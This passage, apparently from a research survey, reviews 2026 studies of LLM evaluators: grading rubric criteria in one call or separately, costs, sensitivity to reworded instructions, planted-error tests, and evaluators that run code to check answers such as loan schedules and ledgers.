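Grading criteria together instead of separately can change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on answers to medical questions, with up to ten criteria per answer. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched on only 36% of the answers. If each verdict changed independently, about 30% of answers with ten criteria would keep all their verdicts, so the changes seem to be spread over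 many answers. Chance explains few of the changes, because repeating the same request with a different random seed changed at most 2% of verdicts.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, measured accuracy on 3,486 decisions about whether a response meets one criterion, such as listing items by date. The table gives the balanced accuracy of two models on a sample of these decisions, with and without written reasoning.

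| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| All criteria in one call, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One call per criterion, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One call per criterion, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate calls added 7 to 12 points and written reasoning added 7 to 9. However, Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that favours separate calls. They had four models grade whole checklists in one call and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, which removed most of the criteria that are easy to grade in one call.

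The four models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label for the "easy" part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its 95.7% accuracy on easy items with separate calls and reasoning partly reflects agreement with itself. Two other models settled the labels for the "hard" items. With reasoning, separate calls beat one call on the hard items by only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen, compared with 16 and 11 on the easy items. So the benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller than in the overall figures.

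Using separate calls with reasoning also narrowed the gap between evaluators. Three models graded the same set of responses. With one call and no reasoning, the share of criteria they counted as met ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

Pan and colleagues warn that separate calls cost more but do not say how much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured both cost and accuracy. They used 1,021 outputs with human labels, including chemistry answers, essays by language learners and chatbot dialogues. Each output had about five criteria on average, for a total of 5,003 judgments. Three inexpensive models graded the outputs twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a single call.

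| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with one call per output | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Cost with one call per criterion | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Accuracy with one call per output, relative to separate calls | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, leaving out the essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Verdicts that differ between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
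| Verdicts that change when the one-call requests are repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the bill was for the text the evaluators wrote, including their reasoning, and they had to write about every criterion with either method.

Grading in one call hardly changed accuracy. Across nine sets of outputs and three evaluators, only four of the 27 differences were statistically clear, two in each direction. The largest were gains of about 6 points for Luna and Gemini on the essays. Both had graded the essays far too harshly, and grading in one call made them slightly less harsh. Luna's scores, for example, went from 1.28 levels below the human scores to 1.05 below. These gains may therefore come from more lenient scoring rather than better reading of the essays.

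These results likely differ from those in *RUBRICEVAL* because Rao and Callison-Burch used newer models and did not select for criteria that had caused disagreement. The number of criteria doesn't explain the difference, since the instructions in *RUBRICEVAL* also had about five on average. The longest rubric in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had ten criteria, so the result may not hold for much longer ones.

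The study focused on decision models, a newer kind of evaluator that judges all the criteria in one request and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. It tested two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each was significantly less accurate than the LLM evaluators in at most six of the 27 comparisons, and the LLM evaluators cost 16 to 357 times as much.

When Jev was confidently wrong on criteria with graded levels, the LLM evaluators gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with one call. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Splitting the rubric into separate calls therefore did not remove these shared errors. Some of the apparent errors may come from questionable labels, because human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 such items that more than one person rated.

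*Autorubric* (2026), the software that Rao and Callison-Burch used to run the LLM evaluators, grades each criterion in a separate call by default so that evaluators don't mix up criteria. Their results suggest that separate calls are an affordable precaution for short rubrics, but not that they reliably improve accuracy.

### Predicting one overall grade

A report from the research organisation RAND seems to contradict *RUBRICEVAL*. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods:

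- a single rubric, graded in one call
- a more detailed rubric, which a model had written from the original
- a list of items, with a separate call for each item and a point for each one met
- a tree of criteria and subcriteria, with a weight for each
- a prompt that an optimisation program had tuned on synthetic examples

The tests of these methods used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The four expert-graded datasets contained school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents ordering DNA. The measure was normalised error, which is the average distance between the model's grade and the expert's as a share of the grading scale.

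The headline result is that the single rubric cut normalised error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the baselines were weaker models, Prometheus 1 and GPT-4.1 nano, using the same single-rubric method, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler method. The detailed results allow a direct comparison of methods, and the table gives the range over the five models.

| Dataset | Alternative to the single rubric | Error with single rubric | Error with alternative | Models that did better with alternative |
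|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted tree | 12–14% | 14–18% | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful requests | Weighted tree | 10–15% | 20–39% | 0 of 5 |
| Biology answers | One call per item | 12–26% | 14–16% | 3 of 5 |
| DNA orders | One call per item | 4–11% | 8–13% | 0 of 5 |

The tree did worse in all ten comparisons, although for GPT-4.1 on the essays the difference was only 0.2 points.

Pan and colleagues test whether evaluators can predict the verdict on each criterion, while Dev and colleagues test whether they can predict one overall grade. An evaluator can judge every subcriterion correctly and still get the overall grade wrong if the formula for combining the verdicts doesn't match how experts weigh them.

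The experts had given each school essay a holistic score from 1 to 6. To build the tree, a model divided the rubric into subcriteria, and an algorithm chose weights that fitted 85 synthetic examples. Mistakes in the subcriteria or the weights add to any mistakes in the grading. For the harmful requests, the grade was the number of people out of three who judged that the model had complied. That grade is close to a yes-or-no judgment, so a weighted average of nine subcriteria probably gives too many middling scores.

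The biology experts, by contrast, worked from a list of 1 to 22 items for each question, so counting the items met is closer to what they did. Here separate calls helped the two mini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26% to 16%, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences are within the margin of error.

Other evidence also suggests that splitting mainly helps weaker evaluators. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models that either chose the better of two answers directly or filled in a checklist of 9 to 12 questions for each answer. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points but did not significantly help the five strongest.

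The other two methods in the RAND study were unreliable. The more detailed rubrics made little difference on most essay tests but raised error on the harmful requests from 10–15% to 44–52%. On the same requests, the tuned prompt raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 47% but left GPT-4.1 mini's almost unchanged. Dev and colleagues suggest the tuning fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Structured prompts usually helped in *AgentJudgeBench*, though perhaps only because they described the scoring rules.

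Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with non-expert human graders. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the difference on the essays was statistically significant.

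These figures come from a regression with a separate term for each grader. Without those terms, the differences are 3.7 and 5.3 points. With three people per dataset, the result depends heavily on who they were. Dev and colleagues call the comparison a preliminary pilot and estimate that the people cost over a thousand times as much as GPT-4.1.

### A rubric with 20 criteria

Suppose a rubric for the thirty-month loan schedule has 20 criteria of 50 tokens each, and the schedule and instructions take up 3,000 tokens. The evaluator costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, roughly the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna. It writes 100 tokens per criterion when it grades all 20 in one call and 150 when it grades each in a separate call, about the ratio Rao and Callison-Burch found for Luna.

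One call then costs $0.0032 and 20 calls cost $0.0158, about five times as much, because the evaluator reads the schedule 20 times. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. With a 90% discount, the 20 calls would cost about $0.0055 if each prompt put the schedule before the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion first, so Luna's discount covered little more than the general instructions. Without a discount, 20 calls on a 30,000-token document would cost about 14 times as much as one.

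Suppose the evaluator judges 90% of criteria correctly in one call and 95% in separate calls. Suppose also that these rates are the same for criteria the schedule meets and criteria it doesn't, and that the evaluator's errors are independent. The rates are invented, and some evaluators may be equally accurate with one call or several. The table shows the expected results for three schedules.

| Criteria the schedule meets | Calls | Met criteria wrongly failed | Unmet criteria wrongly passed | Chance of passing all 20 | Average score |
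|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true score 100%) | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 12% | 90% |
| 20 (true score 100%) | 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 36% | 95% |
| 18 (true score 90%) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.15% | 82% |
| 18 (true score 90%) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10% | 86% |
| 10 (true score 50%) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Almost 0 | 50% |
| 10 (true score 50%) | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Almost 0 | 50% |

If a schedule must pass every criterion, the evaluator almost never accepts a flawed one, but it rejects most flawless ones, even when it grades each criterion in a separate call. For 90% of flawless schedules to pass, it would have to mark each met criterion as met about 99.5% of the time.

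Errors in individual verdicts matter much less when the verdicts are averaged. For the schedule that meets ten criteria, one call gets two verdicts wrong on average, but the errors in each direction cancel, so the expected score is exactly right. A method that is worse at judging individual criteria can therefore be just as good at predicting an overall grade, which is another reason *RUBRICEVAL* and the RAND report can reach different conclusions.

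However, averaging can hide a fatal error. Suppose the schedule that meets 18 criteria fails only on the balance carried into month 12 and the final balance. It still scores over 80%, although the customer can't rely on it. A developer could avoid this by requiring a correct final balance and averaging the remaining criteria.

### Long documents

The text being graded can also be long, even when the rubric is short or absent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, compared with 194 for answers in MT-Bench, the chat benchmark. Two of their six datasets contain research reports, and the other four contain scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews, and long solutions with a right or wrong final answer.

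To measure the effect of length, they divided each dataset into four equal groups, from shortest to longest, and compared how accurately four strong models judged each group without a rubric or reference. Accuracy generally fell with length on the surveys, the solutions and one of the two sets of research reports. On the other set of reports, it was highest in the second-shortest group. Accuracy did not fall with length on creative writing, where some models did better on longer pieces, and it showed no consistent pattern on the medical reviews.

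Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause, as with the longer solutions in ProcessBench. Differences between the datasets also suggest that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Across all models and methods, mean accuracy was 65% on research reports averaging 18,000 tokens but 50% on medical reviews averaging 4,800. The comparison is rough, because evaluators scored the reports one at a time but compared the medical reviews in pairs.

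Whether the evaluator had a reference answer or a rubric often mattered more. On the solutions, a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%, and on the longer research reports, a rubric raised it from 55% to 71%. Providing both was no better on average than providing the reference alone.

The best combination of model and method averaged only 67% accuracy. The score is low partly because Chen and colleagues graded strictly. They required evaluators to match ties exactly, and they counted an error whenever a model refused to grade an output or the output was too long for the model's input limit.

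Some of the mistakes came from judging a document by how much it covered. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. An evaluator could make the same mistake with a much shorter response.

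In a different test of length, Subramanian had evaluators choose between two responses that came with a long background text. The 243 items ranged from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed near 81% at every length. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a small decision model, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to about 58% at 8,000 and 44% at 64,000.

The samples are small, especially at the greatest length, 64,000 tokens, where there were only 17 items and Kev-4B could process nine of them. With 17 items, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so GPT-5.6's accuracy could have dropped noticeably at that length without the test detecting it.

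The overall scores are more reliable, and they show that the best evaluator of short answers may not be the best on long texts. On JudgeBench, the test of objective correctness, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 95% and GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84%, but on the long texts GPT-5.6 led by 81% to 72%.

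## Experiments that reword the evaluator's instructions

A developer would expect an evaluator to give the same verdict whether asked "Is this loan schedule correct?" or "Check whether this loan schedule is accurate". If the verdicts differ, the wording may not be the cause, because running the first prompt twice might also have produced different verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult coding and maths prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. On average, the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts between one run and another. GPT-4.1 ran at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, but the output of a model on a provider's servers can still vary from call to call.

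### Subtracting repeat agreement

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers measure how often verdicts agree across two wordings and subtract repeat agreement. Suppose an evaluator accepts a particular loan schedule with probability p under one prompt and q under another. Two calls with different prompts agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two calls with the first prompt agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two calls with the second agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Subtracting the average of these two repeat figures from the agreement across prompts gives

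−(p − q)²

Rewording therefore lowers agreement by the square of the change in the probability of acceptance. The table shows this loss for three invented evaluators.

| Evaluator | Accepts under prompt 1 | Accepts under prompt 2 | Agreement across prompts | Repeat agreement | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noisy | 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
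| Very noisy | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Rewording reverses the more likely verdict of all three evaluators, yet agreement falls by only 0.04 for the very noisy one. Its verdicts already differ so often when the same wording is repeated that a new wording can't add much disagreement. A small drop is therefore evidence of stability only if agreement between repeated runs is high.

Very different behaviour can also produce the same average loss. A loss of 0.05 could mean that rewording completely reverses the verdict on 5% of items, or that it shifts the probability of acceptance by 22 percentage points on every item. Because a square is never negative, almost any two prompts will produce some loss, so the size of the loss matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

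### JudgeSense

The largest experiment of this kind, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026), tested 25 models on 880 items from four tasks. Each task has five wordings of its instructions, and the models judged each item under two of them. One pair for the factuality task is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." All but one of the models ran at temperature zero, with written reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it.

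Bellibatlu treats a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. When testing against this threshold, Bellibatlu groups models by vendor, because results from three sizes of Qwen3 are not independent evidence.

| Task | Verdict | Items | Evaluators included | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a news summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality of a statement | Yes or no | 250 | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
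| Preference between two chat answers | A or B | 130 | 20 | 0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance of two passages to a query | A or B | 250 | 24 | 0.034 | No |

For preference and relevance, the evidence is too weak to show whether the loss exceeds the threshold. Bellibatlu chose the threshold after seeing the first model's results, and at 0.05 only coherence would pass.

For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 198 of the 250 summaries the same coherence rating under both prompts, so its agreement across wordings was 0.792. Its repeat agreement was 0.998, or one changed rating in 500 repeats. The loss is 0.998 − 0.792 = 0.206, so nearly all of the changed ratings are due to the wording.

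Bellibatlu then ran the same model inside an agent harness, software that normally lets a model work as an agent. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature.

| How Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |

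The loss is smaller in the harness, but the ratings are much less dependable. Rewording the prompt changed 44% of them, compared with 21% for direct calls. The smaller loss is the same false stability as in the invented example. To guard against it, Bellibatlu excluded the eleven combinations of model and task with repeat agreement below 0.90 from the averages.

Coherence stands out partly because its five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss for factuality. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. Coherence also seems hard to rate precisely, since the best evaluator matched the human rating on only 45% of the summaries, and always answering 4 would have matched on 35%. A small wording change may have more influence when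 the evaluator has no firm basis for choosing between a 3 and a 4.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of task. Losses on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini's lower repeat agreement (0.902, against 1.000 for Llama) would tend to shrink its loss, but its agreement across wordings was also higher, at about 0.84 against Llama's 0.67. Among the three sizes of Qwen3, larger models were not consistently more stable. The study includes no OpenAI models.

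Bellibatlu published all the paired prompts, and they look equivalent, but nobody independently checked that they mean the same thing to a reader. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines harmless changes more strictly, as only typos, line breaks and synonyms. It treats a fully rephrased prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. On this view, a developer who rewrites a prompt halfway through a project would have to validate the evaluator again.

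### The withdrawn first version

The first version of *JudgeSense*, from April 2026, reached quite different conclusions, and Bellibatlu has since withdrawn its data. It tested nine models and did not subtract repeat agreement. One of its five factuality prompts asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of "yes" in the other four, and an evaluator that answered all five correctly appeared to contradict itself. Eight of the nine models had almost exactly the same agreement, 0.63, and correcting for the reversed prompt raised it to 1.00 for all eight. The uniform scores suggested a problem with the test, because different models are unlikely to share a weakness so precisely.

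The preference and relevance results were also flawed, because the researchers had not swapped the order of the answers. Eight of the nine models chose answer A every time, whatever the wording, and this counted as perfect agreement. The current version presents every pair in both orders.

Earlier versions of the rebuilt benchmark also had faults. For example, the software assigned pairs of wordings in a pattern that matched the alternation of true and false statements, so the wording gave away the right answer. Bellibatlu found such faults by checking how well simple rules that ignore the items' meaning would score. From another earlier version, which covered only three Anthropic models, Bellibatlu concluded that the task matters more than the evaluator, but withdrew the claim after results for 25 models contradicted it.

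### Majority verdicts on ten questions

Another way to deal with noise is to call the evaluator many times with each prompt and compare the majority verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two answers to each of ten questions, 20 times per prompt. One prompt began by telling the model that it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs, two for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

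Yagubyan concludes that equivalent prompts change the outcome 25% of the time, but ten questions are too few to support a figure that precise. Both models judged the same ten questions, so the 20 cases are not independent. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%.

Some of the five changes may also be due to chance rather than the prompt. If an evaluator prefers one answer 60% of the time, two batches of 20 identical calls will have opposite majorities about 19% of the time. The study does not report how often two batches with the same prompt disagreed, so this chance disagreement cannot be subtracted. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so wording was not the only difference between the prompts.

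The answers in each pair were close in quality by design. When the evaluators scored them separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 across the full set of 29 questions. Rewording the instructions would probably change fewer verdicts on answers of unequal quality. When Yorke reran identical prompts, the outcome changed in 43.4% of cases where GPT-4.1 had reported no difference between the answers, but in only about 5% of cases where it had reported a strong preference.

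### Larger changes to the instructions

Yorke also compared the standard instructions with versions that changed more than the wording, and subtracted the average change between identical runs.

| Change to the instructions | Outcomes that changed | Changes in identical runs | Excess | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
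| Put accuracy ahead of other qualities | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

The first two changes made little difference beyond noise. The third had a much larger effect, but it also removed the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from written reasoning alone. Most of the effect came from ties, which rose from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%.

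Verdicts without reasoning were also more repeatable. When Yorke reran the instructions, 5.6% of these verdicts changed, compared with 21.2% under the standard instructions. They are not necessarily more accurate, because an evaluator that often declares a tie can be very consistent as a result of not distinguishing between the answers. The study has no human verdicts to show which instructions work better.

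The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by only about half a point under the first two changes to the instructions, because verdicts that shifted in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Such changes may therefore not matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better, but they do matter to one who uses each verdict separately, for instance to decide which loan schedules to send to customers.

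### Better instructions or a shifted threshold

If new instructions lead an evaluator to find more errors, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be rejecting more of everything. Telling these apart requires items with known errors and items without any. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used both. They took step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about a picture and a short text, and planted one error in each by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then gave an evaluator the flawed and the sound explanations under three sets of instructions.

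| Instructions | Sound explanations wrongly flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Define the three kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also direct the evaluator to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When the instructions defined the kinds of error, the evaluator found 48 percentage points more of the omissions without raising more false alarms, and it also found more of the other two kinds of error. A lower threshold for reporting errors doesn't explain this improvement, because it would have increased false alarms too.

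The third set of instructions mostly lowered the evaluator's threshold for flagging an explanation. Suppose the evaluator had used the second set and also flagged, at random, three in eight of the explanations it would otherwise have passed. Its false-alarm rate would have risen from 20% to 50%, and it would have found 87% of the omissions. With the third set it found 90%, so most of the apparent gain could come from indiscriminate flagging. It also found fewer contradictions and invented details than with the second set.

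If 100 out of 1,000 loan schedules omitted a late fee and the rates were the same, an evaluator given the second set of instructions would catch 79 of them and wrongly flag 180 sound schedules. With the third set, it would catch 11 more but wrongly flag another 270. That could be worthwhile if a missed fee is very expensive and a second check is cheap.

Repeating a vague prompt is a poor substitute for writing a better one. Park and colleagues took 50 explanations with omissions and asked an LLM evaluator to check each one for errors five times. It found the omission in 28.4% of the calls. If every omission had been equally likely to be found on every call, about 81% would have been found at least once in the five calls, but only 42% were.

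The second set of instructions described exactly the errors that the researchers had planted, which ordinary instructions can't do. A developer who does not expect missing fees, for example, will not think to define omissions. More specific instructions also don't always help. In the RAND study, a prompt tuned on synthetic examples sharply increased one evaluator's error. In proof grading, however, prescribing a structure for reasoning often improved agreement.

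Few of the other instruction comparisons report both kinds of error, so it is often unclear which kind of change they measured. In AgentJudgeBench, for example, the gain from lowering the default score could come from stricter grading alone.

### When the question changes and the evaluator's prompt does not

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models comes from rigid scoring. They reworded the questions put to seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. They then scored the answers both with the conventional automatic rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as an evaluator.

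Conventional scoring rules can mark a good answer down for its form. One counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years". On multiple-choice questions, the rules compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options instead of scoring its written answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template under the conventional rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM evaluator, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent with the LLM evaluator, with an average rank correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

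The evaluator's verdicts closely matched the majority verdicts of three students who marked 3,600 answers (kappa = 0.92). Rule-based marking can work equally well if the rules are flexible enough. On a set of competition maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the LLM evaluator's.

This is compatible with *JudgeSense*. Hua and colleagues tested whether a model's score depends on the wording of the question it answers, whereas Bellibatlu tested whether an evaluator's verdict depends on the wording of its grading instructions. The evaluator in *Flaw or Artifact?* had a reference answer and the same instructions for all 12 templates, so it mainly had to recognise whether two answers meant the same thing. Hua and colleagues did not test the effect of rewording those instructions too.

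However, its criticism of rigid scoring could apply to some of the losses in *JudgeSense*, where a reply that the software can't read counts as a disagreement. On the relevance task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one group of prompts and 12% under the other. Bellibatlu left this result out of the averages because its repeat agreement was too low, but smaller differences of the same kind may remain in the other results.

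In this study, as in Yorke's, the averages were stable even though results on individual questions changed. According to the students, the answers to 27% of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others.

### Whether sensitivity grows with complexity

An evaluator might be more sensitive to the wording of its instructions when it judges a long loan schedule than when it judges a one-line statement, but none of these experiments tests this directly. The closest conclusion is from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who report in *Curse of Knowledge* that evaluators' biases grow with task complexity. However, they studied biases caused by reference answers and rubrics and did not reword the evaluator's instructions. In 1,056 pairs of answers, another model edited the weaker answer to resemble the reference or appeal to the rubric without changing its meaning, and six evaluators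 then scored both answers.

References helped evaluators on the original answer pairs but could mislead them on the edited ones. A reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 1.7 points on the edited pairs. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, a reference raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 4.5 points on the edited pairs.

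The claim about complexity comes from comparing categories of task. Accuracy varied more on reasoning, coding, translation and rewriting than on classification and summarisation. These categories differ in many ways besides complexity, and Li and colleagues did not measure the number of steps or variables in any of them. Judging a translation, for instance, may not involve more steps than judging a summary. The result suggests that a reference can mislead an evaluator more on some kinds of task, but it provides little evidence about thirty-step solutions and none about the wording of instructions.

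A smaller test in the same study varied the number of problems planted in role-play dialogues, up to 20. When evaluators judged all the dimensions of quality together, they reported no more than about 15 problems, however many there were. Judging one dimension at a time removed this ceiling, but the evaluators then reported one or two problems even in dialogues that had none. This adds to the evidence on whether to grade criteria together or separately, but the test again did not vary the wording of the instructions.

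*JudgeSense* cannot answer the question either, because its tasks are short. An evaluator reads a statement, a summary, or a pair of passages or chat answers, and rarely has to follow a chain of steps or track changing values. The larger loss on coherence doesn't show an effect of complexity, since most of it comes from the five-point scale. AgentJudgeBench compared prompts at three levels of difficulty and found no consistent trend, but its prompts differed in their scoring rules as well as their wording.

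In the human checks by Hua and colleagues, Gemma 2's answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for 86% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, but for only 52% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rewording may change a model's answer more easily when the model is unsure, and the same could be true of an evaluator that has lost track of a long schedule. This evidence is indirect, because Gemma 2 was answering questions rather than grading, and harder questions don't necessarily have more steps.

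A direct test would use loan schedules of 5, 30 and 90 months, with and without the same planted error, and give each one to the evaluator several times with each of two equivalent prompts. The researchers would have to report how often the verdicts agree when the same prompt is repeated, as well as how much agreement drops when the prompt is reworded. If longer schedules make the evaluator noisier, agreement under the same prompt will fall, and the drop from rewording could shrink even as the verdicts become less reliable.

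## Experiments that give evaluators tools

Nearly all the evaluators described so far had to reach a verdict by reading and reasoning alone. A tool-using evaluator can run code, search the web or inspect files before judging. For example, it could grade the loan schedule by recalculating all thirty balances with a short program and comparing them with those in the solution, instead of working out each balance from the previous one itself.

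### How a tool-using evaluator reaches a verdict

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, print an example of the whole procedure. A user had asked for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. The evaluator had to choose the better of two responses, and it did so in five stages:

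1. It picked out two requirements that a program could check, the capitals and the number of Os.
2. It wrote a few lines of Python to check them.
3. The software around the model ran the code.
4. The evaluator read the output. Response A had 58 Os and was entirely in capitals, while response B had 60 Os but included lower-case letters.
5. It combined these results with the request and chose A.

Qwen3-8B, the model Xu and colleagues built this evaluator from, judged the same pair without code. It counted phrase by phrase and got 23 Os in A and 20 in B, but then chose B partly because B supposedly had more Os. Counting letters is a small state-tracking task, since the model has to keep a running total through the whole text.

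An evaluator can run several programs in turn, using the output of each to decide what to check next. Systems differ in how they decide whether to use a tool. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes some that follow a fixed rule, such as sending every answer of a certain type to a code interpreter, and others that search only when the evidence for a claim seems too weak. A few run new tests, for instance by operating the app they are judging. Code execution and search were the most common tools in the 34 systems the survey classifies.

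### A ledger with five accounts

Suppose a model receives the opening balances of five accounts and a list of 30 transactions, and replies with only the five final balances. Eighteen transactions affect one account each and twelve move money between two accounts, so a full check takes 42 balance updates. Transaction 21 reverses the transfer in transaction 9, and transaction 26 charges account E a fee of 1% of its balance.

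An evaluator that grades by reading has to make all 42 updates while tracking five balances, and must look back twelve transactions to find the amount to reverse. If it has a 1% chance of getting each update wrong, independently of the others, it will get all the balances right only 66% of the time. The other 34% of the time, it will probably reject a correct answer.

With a code interpreter, the evaluator can replay the ledger instead:

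```python
for source, target, amount in transactions:
    if source: balance[source] -= amount
    if target: balance[target] += amount
print(balance == claimed)
```

A deposit has no source, and a withdrawal has no target. The reversal is transaction 9 with the source and target swapped. The fee needs an extra line because its amount depends on E's balance at that point. Replaying the ledger eliminates arithmetic errors, skipped updates and the use of outdated balances.

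A program doesn't prevent every error. If the transactions are in a file, the program can read them directly, but if they are scattered through a page of prose, the evaluator has to type them in and may leave one out. The evaluator can also misread a rule. Suppose E holds $1,000 when the bank charges the 1% fee and receives a $400 deposit afterwards, so the correct final balance is $1,390. An evaluator that applies the fee at the end of the month will take 1% of $1,400, get $1,386, and reject the correct answer, even though its program ran without errors.

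The table shows how often an evaluator would accept a correct answer if it misread a rule in 3% of ledgers, whatever the method, and made a typing error in 0.1% of transactions. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that every error changes a final balance.

| Method | 30 transactions | 300 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 64% | 1.4% |
| Program that reads the transactions from a file | 97% | 97% |
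| Program with transactions typed in by the evaluator | 94% | 72% |

The program removes the errors that compound with length, but it doesn't prevent misreading, and typing in the data brings back a smaller compounding error. If the bank forbids overdrafts, comparing final balances also won't show that account C went below zero in transaction 12 and recovered later.

Tools don't eliminate even purely computational errors. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, a 2025 study of models that predict what code will output, found that tools removed about 50–60% of computation errors. The models were solving problems rather than grading.

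### Judging code without running it

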